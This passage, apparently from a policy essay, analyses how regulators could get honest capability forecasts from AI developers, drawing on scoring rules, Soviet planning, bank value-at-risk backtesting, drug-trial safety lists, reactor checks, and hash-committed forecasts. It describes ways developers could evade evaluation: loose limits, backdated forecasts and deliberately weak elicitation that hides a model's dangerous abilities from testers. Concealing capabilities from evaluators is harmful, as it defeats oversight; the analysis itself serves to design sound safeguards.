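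How much an exceedance harms a developer depends on what follows it. A short confidential notice is a minor burden, while a three-month delay to a company's main product could be very expensive. Some developers might even welcome an exceedance, because news that a model surprised its own makers is good advertising. A company that wanted this attention would set its limit too low.

The premise that a high limit costs nothing is the weakest, because a government can attach a cost to it.

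### Charging for inaccurate limits

A scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

A scoring rule that looks sensible can reward the wrong forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and reported its true average each day, while another always predicted 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly smaller average error, because that score rewards forecasters for reporting the median, which in this case was far below the average. If a government scored forecast limits the same way, it would reward developers for reporting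 their median forecast instead of their 95% limit.

For a 95% limit, the standard scoring rule gives a penalty of 0.95 for each point the result is above the limit and 0.05 for each point it is below. With a limit of 66.4, the penalty is 0.32 for a result of 60 and about 8.2 for a result of 75. Raising the limit by one point adds 0.05 to the penalty when the result is below the limit and subtracts 0.95 when it is above. These effects balance when the result has a 95% chance of being below the limit, so a developer that cares only about the score will register its honest limit.

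But the developer also cares about K. If Y is the uncertain result, its expected total cost is

0.95 × E[max(Y − u, 0)] + 0.05 × E[max(u − Y, 0)] + K × [1 − F(u)]

where E means the average under the developer's belief. Raising u slightly changes this cost at the rate F(u) − 0.95 − K·f(u), where f is the density of the belief, or roughly the chance that the result falls within half a point of u. The best limit is where this rate is zero:

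F(u) = 0.95 + K·f(u)

K is in the same units as the score, so K = 20 means that an exceedance hurts the developer as much as a scoring charge for a result 21 points above the limit. For the belief with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives these limits:

| Cost of an exceedance (K) | Limit the developer registers | Chance of an exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4 | 5% (1 in 20) |
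| 5 | 70 | 2.3% (1 in 43) |
| 20 | 74 | 0.8% (1 in 130) |
| 100 | 80 | 0.15% (1 in 670) |

Scoring therefore helps a great deal, since without it the developer would have registered 100 whatever the value of K. With scoring, even a very large K moves the registered limit by only about 14 points, because a bell curve leaves little chance of extreme results. If the developer's belief instead followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a fatter tail, and the honest limit were the same, K = 100 would push the registered limit to about 88.

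However, scoring can't remove the looseness completely. The expected score is best at the honest limit, so moving the limit slightly barely changes the score. Raising the limit from 66.4 to 67.4 worsens the expected score by almost nothing but reduces the chance of an exceedance by about one percentage point, so any positive K makes the increase worthwhile. A limit of 74, which looks only 8 points too high, removes more than four-fifths of the alarms.

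A government could multiply the charges by ten, which has the same effect as dividing K by ten. With K = 20, the limit would fall from 74 to about 68. But honest developers would also pay more. A developer with this belief that registers its true limit expects to pay about 1 unit per forecast, only because the result is uncertain, and the heavier charges would raise that to about 10. The developer might decline to take part if the scheme were voluntary, like the EU's Code of Practice.

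Larger stakes may also distort forecasts. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and experiments to study proper scoring rules when payments are larger, when forecasters have a financial stake in the event, and when they can hedge their predictions. They found complex distortions in the beliefs people reported.

The charges have the useful side effect of rewarding developers for reducing their uncertainty. If a developer trains an intermediate model and halves the standard deviation of its forecast from 10 to 5, its expected charge for an honest forecast falls by about half a unit. Intermediate models are expensive, so this is worthwhile only if a unit is worth a lot of money. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the general point that all proper rules reward honest reporting, but some give forecasters a stronger reason than others to get better information.

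### Cancelling the developer's stake

If the government knows K, it can in theory restore honest forecasting. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied forecasters who care about the decision their forecast will inform. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier combines a proper score with a payment that cancels whatever she gains or loses from the mayor's decision.

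By the same logic, a government would pay the developer K after every exceedance. Voters would probably dislike a scheme that pays companies when their models turn out unexpectedly dangerous. The government could get the same effect by imposing the cost on every model, for example by inspecting each one thoroughly whether or not it exceeded its limit. The developer would then gain nothing from a loose limit, but the government would have to pay for many more inspections.

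The payment works only as well as the government's estimate of K. Suppose K is 20. If the government pays 15, the developer still loses 5 from an exceedance and registers a limit of 70. If the government pays 25, the developer gains 5 from an exceedance and registers a limit of about 59, giving itself an 18% chance of exceeding it. Boutilier proved more generally that if the decision maker knows each of the forecaster's stakes to within some margin of error, the forecaster can gain at most twice that margin by misreporting.

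The harm an exceedance would do to a developer is hard to estimate. It depends on how close the developer's competitors are, the planned release date of the model and how the press would react. It could also change between registration and the final test.

### When a high forecast brings duties

In the cases so far, the developer gains by forecasting high, but other rules give it a reason to forecast low. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised tighter security for a model "forecasted to reach" the High tier, so a lower forecast would have postponed the expense. A high public forecast might also alarm customers, neighbours of a data centre or members of a parliament. The developer is then like Boutilier's weather forecaster, who wants to influence a decision that someone will make before the outcome is known.

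A rule can give a developer reasons both to raise its registered limit and to lower it. In this example, the developer has the same belief as before, faces the 0.95 and 0.05 charges, and loses 20 if the result exceeds its limit. If it registers a limit above 60, it must also strengthen its security before training, at a cost of D.

If the developer accepts the security duty, its best limit is still 74, because D is the same for every limit above 60. Its expected cost is then about 1.4 plus D. If it avoids the duty, its best limit is exactly 60, with an expected cost of about 4.5. It will therefore register 60 if the security work costs more than about 3.1 and 74 if it costs less, but never its honest limit of 66.4.

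The government would have trouble interpreting either number. At 60, the model has a 16% chance of scoring higher, about three times the honest rate, so false alarms would be common. At 74, alarms would be about a sixth as common as they should be. Worse, the government might conclude from the 60 that the model needs no extra security, even though the developer itself sees a one-in-six chance of a higher score.

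A smoother rule can balance the two incentives. Suppose each extra point on the limit adds a fixed cost c in security work. The best limit then satisfies F(u) = 0.95 + K·f(u) − c, and the honest limit is best if c equals K·f(66.4), or about 0.21. But that value works only for a developer whose forecast has a standard deviation of 10. The required c is about 0.41 for a standard deviation of 5 and about 0.10 for 20. To set c, the government would need to know how uncertain the developer is, which is part of what it hoped to learn from the forecast.

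Keeping the threshold secret would help a little. Boutilier notes that forecasters have less reason to misreport if they don't know how the decision maker will use the forecast, but they can still guess. Companies would also reasonably object to a law that imposed costly duties at a threshold they couldn't find out.

A more ambitious approach gives the forecaster a share in the outcome of the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a forecaster that cares only about its score can gain by steering the user towards the wrong action. One remedy in the paper is to score the forecaster mainly on how well things turn out for the user, and to add a smaller accuracy score so that it still has a reason to be exactly honest. A government can't easily do this with an AI developer, because most of the outcomes the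 government cares about, such as attacks that never happen, are hard to measure and reward.

If the rule bases security duties on a forecast's median and alarms on its limit, a developer can also register a low median and a high limit, say 40 and 80, and attribute the gap to uncertainty. This avoids the duties and nearly all the alarms. A government can make this less attractive by scoring both numbers or by basing the security duties on the limit.

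### When developers forecast again and again

Soviet economic planners faced the reverse of this problem. Factory managers knew better than the planners how much their factories could produce, and understated it to get targets that were easy to beat. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) analysed a 1971 reform that let factories choose their own targets. A higher target earned a larger planned bonus. The factory then received a little extra for each unit above its target and lost more for each unit below.

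Suppose the planners suggest a target of 80 units with a bonus of 100 roubles. Each unit the factory adds to the target raises the planned bonus by 10 roubles. Each unit it produces above its chosen target earns 7, and each unit it falls short costs 13. A factory that knows it will produce 100 units does best by truthfully choosing a target of 100, which gets it 300 roubles, while a target of 90 or 110 would get it 270.

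Weitzman also showed that a factory unsure of its output chooses the target it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of reaching, where α is the rate for extra units, β the rate for raising the target and γ the penalty for falling short. With rates of 7, 10 and 13, that chance is 50%, so the target is the factory's median forecast. With rates of 0.05, 1 and 1.05, the chance is 5%, and the scheme gives the same incentive as the 0.95/0.05 scoring rule. Weitzman suggested using the scheme in the United States too, for example when the government hires a firm to build a pilot nuclear reactor to find out what such a reactor would cost.

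This analysis covers a single period, and Weitzman acknowledged that the scheme didn't fully solve a problem that arises over several. Planners tend to base next year's target on this year's output, so a factory that does well gets a harder target. The factory may therefore produce less than it could, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory earns 1 rouble for each unit above its target, and each year the planners move the target halfway towards the previous year's output. One extra unit this year earns 1 rouble now but raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, these later losses are worth about 0.83 roubles today, so the extra unit earns only 0.17. Weitzman's later paper, *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), includes this feedback in a model of the factory's decisions over many periods.

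If a developer's forecasts prove accurate, the government could allow it a smaller margin next time. Suppose a developer's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it registers an honest limit 16 points above its median, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Its next few results happen to land within 3 points of the median, so the government concludes that it can forecast very well and allows it a margin of only 10 points. If its standard deviation is still 10, its chance of an exceedance has risen to 16%. A developer that foresees this has a reason to register wide limits from the start, so that nobody comes to expect narrow ones.

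The ratchet could also affect the results, because a developer can put less work into elicitation, just as a factory can produce less than it is able to. A lower measured score is less likely to exceed the current forecast, and it gives the government a lower starting point for judging the next one.

Governments would find it hard to prevent this by promising to leave the rules alone. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that planners usually don't commit to how they will revise targets, and that this is crucial to the ratchet effect. In their model, a productive firm may hide its ability in the first period to get an easier scheme in the second, and the planner may have to offer better terms early on to persuade it not to. They expect some form of the effect in any long relationship where one side knows more and the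 other learns over time. A regulator that reviews a company's forecasts every year has this kind of relationship with the company.

Evidence is mixed on how strong the ratchet effect would be. According to lecture slides by Grigoriadis, self-set targets failed in the Soviet Union because of it. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies of capitalist firms in which workers restricted their output. But *Optimal Ratcheting in Executive Compensation* cites recent findings that firms build only part of a manager's past performance into later contracts, and *The Ratchet Effect* argues that earlier tests could find the effect where none exists.

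Competition can also weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which large ratchet effects nearly disappeared once there was competition in the labour market. This is less reassuring for forecasts, because a developer can't easily switch regulators.

### Planning and reputation

A company needs accurate forecasts to decide how many chips to buy, when to release the model and how strongly to protect it. If it expects a score of about 50 but prepares for 90, it will waste money on security and testing. This is the usual reply to the argument that developers may forecast loosely, and it is a good reason to think they try to forecast accurately.

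This is a weaker reason to think that developers would register their real forecasts. A company could plan around 66 and register 80. Some connection between the two numbers would restrain it, such as a duty to protect the model to the level of the registered limit, or a serious risk that investigators or a former employee would reveal the internal forecast. Keeping two forecasts would be easy for a small team in charge of both, but it is awkward inside a large company, because staff who have seen the real one must sign or defend the other.

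Reputation can encourage either loose or honest limits. A company that exceeds its limit in public may look careless, and that embarrassment, which is part of K, gives it a reason to raise the limit. Reputation encourages honest limits only if customers, investors and regulators also think less of a company whose limits are always far too high. They would have to compare limits with results over several years, and a limit of 80 followed by a score of 50 is not very newsworthy. Specialists might notice, and a published ranking of developers by score would help them. There is no direct evidence yet of how AI developers would behave, though banks and drug sponsors have worked under comparable rules.

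### Telling a loose forecast from an uncertain one

A wide limit doesn't prove bad faith, because an honest developer may be less certain. A developer with a mean forecast of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 registers a limit of 74 if the penalty for exceeding it is 20. An entirely honest developer with the same mean and a standard deviation of just under 15 also registers 74. No single result could tell the two developers apart.

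An outsider can tell an honest developer from a loose one by their forecasting records, but this takes many forecasts. Results exceed an honest developer's limits 5% of the time, so an outsider needs 59 independent forecasts without an exceedance before an honest developer's chance of such a run falls below 5%. Even the loose developer would produce such a run only about 63% of the time. Measuring how far results fall from the median takes fewer forecasts. If the loose developer registers its honest median along with the limit of 74, the limit implies a standard deviation of nearly 15, while the results will have a standard deviation of 10. With about 25 independent forecasts, an outsider could detect this difference roughly four times out of five. But twenty forecasts about one model count as far fewer than twenty independent ones, because the model's abilities tend to rise together.

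Such a record shows only that the limits were too wide. An honest developer may have underestimated its own forecasting skill. Proving intent takes other evidence, such as an internal forecast with a lower maximum, or a budget that makes sense only if the developer expected a weaker model.

Outsiders can judge a single limit best when the developer forecasts an ordinary benchmark from a fairly large trial model trained in the same way. Published errors for such forecasts suggest a margin of 5 to 10 points, so the developer would need to explain a margin of 30. Comparing forecasts for different abilities may also help. If a developer sets narrow limits for school maths and wide ones for hacking, even though its smaller models improved just as steadily at both, outsiders have reason to suspect that it widened the hacking limit for fear of an alarm.

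Outsiders have almost nothing to compare the upper limit of a developer's forecast with when small models completely lack the ability being forecast. A dishonest developer could register the same very high limit as an honest one and give the same explanation.

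## Other fields where a firm's own prediction sets the alarm

Banks, drug companies and nuclear reactor operators already work under rules that compare results with the firm's own prediction. None of these rules covers AI, so applying them to AI developers is an analogy. But they offer evidence of how firms and regulators behave when an alarm depends on the firm's own prediction.

### Banks and their daily loss limits

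A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) in proportion to its trading risk. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks measure this risk with their own models. Each day the model forecasts the next day's value-at-risk, the loss the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A larger loss is called an exceedance.

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body, set out how to check these limits in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank counts the days when its loss exceeded the limit over the past year, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three such days. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and determines a multiplier. The bank's required capital is its value-at-risk, calculated over ten days, times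 this multiplier.

The last two columns of the table give the chance of each outcome for a bank whose limit really covers 99% of days and for one whose limit covers only 97%.

| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Limit covers 99% | Limit covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
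| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

If daily results follow a bell curve, a limit that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% higher than one that covers 97%. No single cut-off separates banks with accurate 99% limits well from banks whose limits cover only 97% of days. A cut-off of five exceedances would fail about 11% of the accurate banks, and a cut-off of ten would pass 78% of the others.

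The Committee therefore decided that in the yellow zone the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to explain each exceedance, which might come from a faulty system, an imprecise model, bad luck or a change in its positions during the day. In the red zone the increase is almost automatic, with a rare exception for when a single market upheaval causes many exceedances at once.

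Banks' positions, like developers' plans, can change after the forecast. The model estimates the risk of the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but its traders then buy and sell. The Committee chose to test one-day limits because positions change too much over ten days. It also urged banks to compare each limit with both the actual profit or loss and the one they would have had if their positions had stayed the same. The comparison with unchanged positions is the fairer test of the model, while the comparison with the actual result shows whether the limit covered what happened. A developer that doubles its compute halfway through a training run would need a similar pair of comparisons.

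The banking rule's greatest strength is that a high limit costs the bank money. Suppose a bank's honest limit is $100 million and, for simplicity, its required capital is three times the limit, or $300 million. If it reports a limit of $150 million instead, its losses will almost never exceed that limit, but it will need $450 million of capital.

A bank short of capital is therefore tempted to set its limit too low. If its daily results follow a bell curve, a limit of about $88 million covers 98% of days and requires only $265 million of capital. The Committee chose its penalties to cancel this kind of saving. A bank with 98% coverage should have five exceedances in 250 days, and the resulting multiplier of 3.4 brings its requirement back to $300 million. But the bank has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Even if the supervisor applied every increase in full, the bank's average requirement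 would be about $293 million, roughly 4% less than the honest bank's $305 million.

### How banks behaved

The first study of named banks' daily figures found that the banks overstated their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. Losses should have exceeded accurate 99% limits on about 74 of those days, but they exceeded the banks' limits on only two. The researchers estimated the overstatement at between 19% and 79%. They attributed it partly to extreme caution and partly to the way banks added up risks from different businesses, which made too little allowance for gains in one business offsetting losses in another.

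This is the best evidence that firms may set loose limits even when doing so is expensive. The banks may not have been trying to avoid alarms, since a bank that misjudges how its risks combine will also report too high a limit. An AI developer might face no such expense for a high limit, so the same caution could produce an even looser forecast.

The way banks measured their results may also have hidden some exceedances. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees, commissions and the day's trading revenue, which value-at-risk was not meant to cover. If a bank with a value-at-risk of $100 million loses $105 million on its positions but earns $10 million in fees, it records a loss of $95 million and no exceedance. Frésard and colleagues concluded that such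 data could lead supervisors to accept a faulty model and could significantly reduce the capital a bank had to hold.

The safety margin was much smaller during the financial crisis. Chen and Zheng's student paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, found 47 exceedances over 4,340 trading days at five large Canadian banks during the crisis, close to the 43 expected, although the results differed between banks. A limit that is far too high in a calm market can therefore be about right, or too low, when the market is turbulent.

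*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports larger swings at large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 exceedances per bank each quarter, close to the roughly 0.63 that accurate limits would produce, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled out. The limits were too high in the quiet years and too low in the crisis, so the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. A government that judged a developer by its average record could miss similar errors.

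Begley and colleagues then tested whether banks underreported risk when capital was scarce. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter, more than double the average. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for market-wide shocks in each quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, after a poor quarter for the bank's shares, and when the financial system was under stress.

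A bank's model could get worse at the same time as its capital falls, without any deliberate underreporting. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceedances has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces many of these consequences, so another exceedance does it less harm. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceedances in the following quarter as banks just below it.

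A bank with five exceedances may well have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Begley and colleagues also found a possible method of underreporting. Banks choose how much weight to give past market swings, and banks with little capital had limits that responded less to those swings.

Taken together, the studies suggest that banks leaned towards caution when capital was plentiful and towards saving capital when it was scarce. AI developers might show a similar pattern. A developer's registered limit would be least trustworthy when the developer is short of money or racing a competitor to release a model, because a delay then does it more harm than usual. The developer would err by setting its limit too high, to avoid notices, whereas a bank saves capital by setting its limit too low.

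### What the later banking rules changed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has since closed several of these gaps. Under the January 2023 version of its *Internal models approach*, banks base their capital on expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, so the size of a loss beyond the limit now affects how much capital they need. They still use value-at-risk to test their models. The multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2.0 instead of 3 to 4, but the penalties are proportionally the same. Five exceedances still add about 13%, and ten add a third.

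Banks must now leave fees and commissions out of the results. They count exceedances twice, once using actual results and once using the results that unchanged positions would have produced, and the higher count decides the zone. If a bank can't supply its limit or its result for a day, that day counts as an exceedance, so the bank gains no advantage by losing an unfavorable number. The same principle would suit a developer that failed to register a forecast or run the agreed test.

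The Committee also added tests for each trading desk, because a bank's overall results can hide an inaccurate model at one desk. If a desk's model is accurate, its losses should exceed the 99% limit two or three times a year and the 97.5% limit about six times. If they exceed the 99% limit more than 12 times or the 97.5% limit more than 30 times, the bank must replace its own model for that desk with the standardised approach, a formula written by the regulators.

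Each desk must also compare the daily profits its risk model calculates with those from its ordinary pricing systems. If the two series have a rank correlation below 0.7, or their distributions differ by too much, the desk can no longer use its model. This test can reveal, before a large loss occurs, that a model leaves out part of the desk's risk. A developer could similarly check its forecasting method on small and intermediate models instead of waiting for the largest one to produce a surprise.

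### Drug trials and the list of expected reactions

Under the US rule 21 CFR 312.32 (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*), a company that sponsors a drug trial must quickly tell the regulator about any serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. A reaction is unexpected if the sponsor's own document about the drug, the investigator brochure, doesn't list it or lists only a milder or more general form. If the brochure lists only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected because it is more severe.

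The sponsor must report a reaction within 15 calendar days of deciding that it qualifies, or within 7 days of first hearing of it if it was fatal or life-threatening. It must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction that the brochure already lists. Sending a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm. This protection probably makes sponsors more willing to report, and a rule for AI developers could include it too.

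Because the sponsor writes the list, it could avoid urgent reports by listing every reaction it can think of. The US rule limits this by disregarding reactions that the brochure mentions only as typical of similar drugs or as likely from the drug's pharmacology. The European Commission goes further in its questions and answers on the EU's clinical trials regulation. In the EU, the list of expected serious reactions is called the reference safety information, and a sponsor faces these restrictions:

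- It should list only reactions that people taking the drug have already had, usually more than once, and for which there is reasonable evidence that the drug was the cause.
- It must use specific terms. "Infections" is too broad, so it has to name pneumonia or sepsis.
- It can never list a fatal reaction as expected for a drug that has no marketing approval in the EU or certain other countries.
- It must state how often each reaction has occurred, and a higher frequency makes the reaction unexpected again.
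- It may need separate lists for different diseases or for children.

The Commission's sample table lists intestinal perforation in 9 of 328 patients, or 2.7%. If the sponsor later found a rate of 6%, it would have to report perforation as unexpected even though the table lists it.

A sponsor also needs the regulators' approval to add an expected reaction to the list, and the Commission recommends one update a year. Until the regulators approve a new list, the sponsor must use the old one, and it can't relabel earlier reactions. If the doctor running the trial thinks the drug may have caused a reaction, the sponsor can record its disagreement but can't overrule the doctor.

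These restrictions work partly because the EU counts a reaction as expected only once patients have had it, even if the sponsor confidently predicted it from the drug's chemistry. A similar AI rule would count an ability as expected only if the developer had already measured it in an earlier model. Developers would find it hard to evade the rule by listing too many abilities as expected, but every planned improvement would count as a surprise. The developer's knowledge of its data and training plan would have no effect on the alarm, even though that knowledge was the reason for using its forecast.

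There is less evidence on how drug sponsors behave than on how banks do. EFPIA, the European drug industry association, surveyed its members for its *Position Paper on Reference Safety Information* (2016). Of the 16 companies that replied, 14 said regulators had told them not to list reactions seen only once. Thirteen said regulators had asked them to state how severe the reactions were, and ten had received conflicting advice about whether to list non-serious reactions. Regulators in one country sometimes accepted a list that those in another rejected for the same trial.

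The survey shows that regulators enforced limits on the lists, but not that sponsors had padded them to avoid reporting. As an industry association, EFPIA has an interest in describing regulators' objections as excessive. It also argued, reasonably, for flexibility on the grounds that a single well-documented case of a reaction typical of drugs can be convincing. The Commission's guidance now allows such a case with a strong justification.

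EFPIA complained that the approval requirement delayed trials when lists were rejected. Since the list is part of the investigator brochure, a rejection could also keep new safety information from doctors and patients in the EU while those elsewhere received it. The Commission now lets sponsors add urgent safety information to other parts of the brochure without changing the list. A rule for AI would similarly need to let a developer warn people about a dangerous ability without waiting for a regulator to decide whether to change the registered limit.

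### Nuclear reactors and the reactivity check

A nuclear reactor runs steadily when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last. Reactivity measures how far the core is from this balance. Fresh fuel would produce too many neutrons, so in the most common type of power reactor, operators dissolve boron in the cooling water to absorb some of them, then reduce the boron as the fuel is used up. Before each fuel cycle, the operator or its fuel supplier calculates how much boron the core will need at each stage.

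The operator then compares the prediction with the boron actually needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard technical specifications for such reactors allow a gap of 1% in reactivity in either direction. For example, if each part per million of boron reduced reactivity by 0.008%, 1% would correspond to 125 parts per million. With a prediction of 1,000 parts per million, the operator would have to act on a measurement below 875 or above 1,125.

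Operators make this check after refuelling and then about once a month. If the gap is too large, they have a few days to re-examine the core design and safety analysis, show that the reactor can keep running safely, and set any restrictions it needs. Otherwise they must shut it down. The safety analysis relies on the same understanding of the core as the prediction, so a large gap in either direction may mean that the analysis is wrong too.

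An operator gains little by biasing its prediction, because the regulator sets the width of the band and raising the prediction makes a low measurement more likely to fall outside the band. An AI alarm that reacts only to high scores lacks this protection. There seems to be no study like those of the banks on whether operators have tried to bias their predictions.

The operator may adjust its predicted curve to match the measurements only until the fuel has produced the equivalent of 60 days at full power. The curve then stays fixed for the rest of the fuel cycle. The adjustment corrects small errors in the starting point, while the deadline prevents the operator from changing the prediction to remove a gap that grows later.

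Even a physical measurement needs interpretation. Only one form of boron, boron-10, absorbs neutrons strongly, and the reactor gradually uses it up. A chemical test of the total boron can therefore differ from the forecast even when the core is behaving as predicted. Engineers can measure the share of boron-10 and correct for this. Developers can't make a comparable correction to a hacking score for weak elicitation, because nobody knows what the model would have scored with perfect elicitation.

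### What AI training lacks

The most serious difference from banking is that AI developers complete few large training runs. A bank gets 250 results a year. A developer that completes two large runs a year and registers one cyber forecast for each would need 125 years to get as many. Registering twenty forecasts per run would shorten this to a little over six years, but forecasts for the same run would not be independent of one another. The developer would also have changed its methods many times by then.

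The Basel method can be applied to a smaller sample, but it then detects inaccurate limits much less reliably. With twenty independent forecasts and 95% limits, the Committee's formula would start the yellow zone at three exceedances and the red zone at six. A developer whose results exceeded its limits 15% of the time, three times the claimed rate, would still have a 40% chance of staying in the green zone.

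Having few observations is less of a problem when the prediction is precise. A reactor operator can learn something important from a single measurement because engineers understand the physics well enough to justify a narrow predicted range. An honest forecast of a dangerous ability that small models lack is usually too wide for one result to show whether the developer understood its model.

Copying only the coloured zones would also leave out the capital charge that makes them useful. The Basel test checks whether a bank's limits are too low, so a bank with no exceedances is in the green zone however high its limits are. The capital charge discourages banks from setting limits too high.

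Banks, drug sponsors and reactor operators also follow a public formula or standard, and a regulator can reject their method or list. AI regulators have no agreed formula for turning trial runs into a forecast limit, and no equivalent of banking's standardised approach to impose on a developer whose forecasts repeatedly fail. An outside body could approve each forecast, but it would need a basis for judging whether the limit was reasonable.

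Finally, firms in these fields have less control than AI developers over the result used to check their predictions. Market prices determine most of a bank's trading loss, patients' bodies determine their reactions, and the physics of a reactor's core determines how much boron it needs. Until the Committee excluded fees, banks could still make their results look better by including them. An AI developer usually trains the model, chooses the tools and runs the test, so it has more ways to influence the score.

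## What outsiders cannot see and what they can check

Because the developer controls the training run, the tools and the test, an outsider depends on it for three facts: what it believed before the run, what it did during training and testing, and what result it got. Suppose again that the developer expects its model to solve about 40% of the cyber tasks and sets a 95% limit of 55%, and that the finished model can solve 62%. The developer must then give notice, but it can avoid doing so by hiding any one of the three facts.

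A developer could hide what it believed by backdating a forecast. After seeing a model's score, its staff could write a forecast with a limit of 70% and date it to the previous January. If the only record is on the company's own computers, an outsider can't tell this file from a genuine forecast.

If the limit of 55% is genuine and public, the developer could still hide a capability above it by giving the model few tools and one attempt at each task, then reporting a score of 50%. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative, meaning a dangerous ability that testers fail to detect. If the developer had also registered a higher limit for a run with twice the compute, it could falsely claim afterwards that the run had used that much.

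A developer could skip the test or keep the score to itself. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders couldn't know whether the company had skipped the tests or withheld the results. A developer can also test a slightly different model from the one it releases. OpenAI tested near-final versions of o1 for danger, and its head of safety systems said later changes were too minor to cause a significant jump, according to CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*. He may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't check his claim.

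### Fixing a forecast with a hash

A developer can rule out backdating without revealing its forecast. It needs a hash function, which is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A widely used one, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing 55% to 56% gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. The developer would take these steps:

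1. It writes a file that names the training run, the test and the test conditions, and gives the median and the limit.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and keeps the file secret.
3. Before training begins, it computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that it can't alter later, such as a newspaper or a public register.
4. It trains and tests the model.
5. It publishes the file, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

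The random number prevents guessing. Only about 5,000 pairs of a whole-number median and a limit at or above it are possible, so without the random number a rival who knew the format could hash them all in a moment and see which one matched.

A match proves that the developer had written those numbers by the date of publication, but not that it believed them or wrote no others. A developer could publish eleven hashes, for forecasts with limits of 45%, 50% and so on up to 95%. After a score of 62%, it would reveal only the file with the 65% limit. This would make it look like an excellent forecaster, because its penalty under the scoring rule for 95% limits would be only 0.15, while an honest developer with the same uncertainty should expect a penalty of nearly 1.

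Each run must have exactly one forecast. A register could enforce this by numbering every large run before training and accepting one hash of a forecast for each number. The developer would have to reveal the forecast behind every hash, including those for runs it cancelled. Any forecast it didn't reveal would count as an exceedance, just as bank regulators count a day with missing data as one.

A developer could still register one planned run under three names and later report that it had cancelled two. Someone would have to compare the register with the company's chip use and confirm that training had not begun before the developer published the hash. Outsiders could not do this without the company's computing records, but someone with access to them could do it fairly easily, because a large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks.

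### A sealed copy with a government institute

The developer could instead deposit the forecast itself with a government institute. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the obvious candidates. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company already has voluntary agreements with both and gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent. Under these agreements the institutes test models and look for security flaws, so keeping forecasts would be a new task for them.

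If a developer publishes only a hash of its forecast, it can refuse to reveal the file when it dislikes the outcome. An institute with a sealed copy can open it anyway. The institute can also check at the start that the forecast has a number, a named test and a confidence level, which nobody can tell from a hash. If the developer publishes the hash as well, outsiders can later confirm that the institute hasn't altered its copy, which could matter to a foreign government that distrusts the institute.

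The institute could also run the named test itself, which would address weak elicitation and missing results. Charnock and colleagues note that the usual safeguards can hide how capable a model is, so the institute would need a version without them. It would also need time, and Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety risks, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

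### Refitting the developer's curve

A dated forecast can still be loose, because developers are tempted to set high limits. To judge whether a limit is reasonable, an outsider needs the results of the small trial runs and the curve the developer fitted to them.

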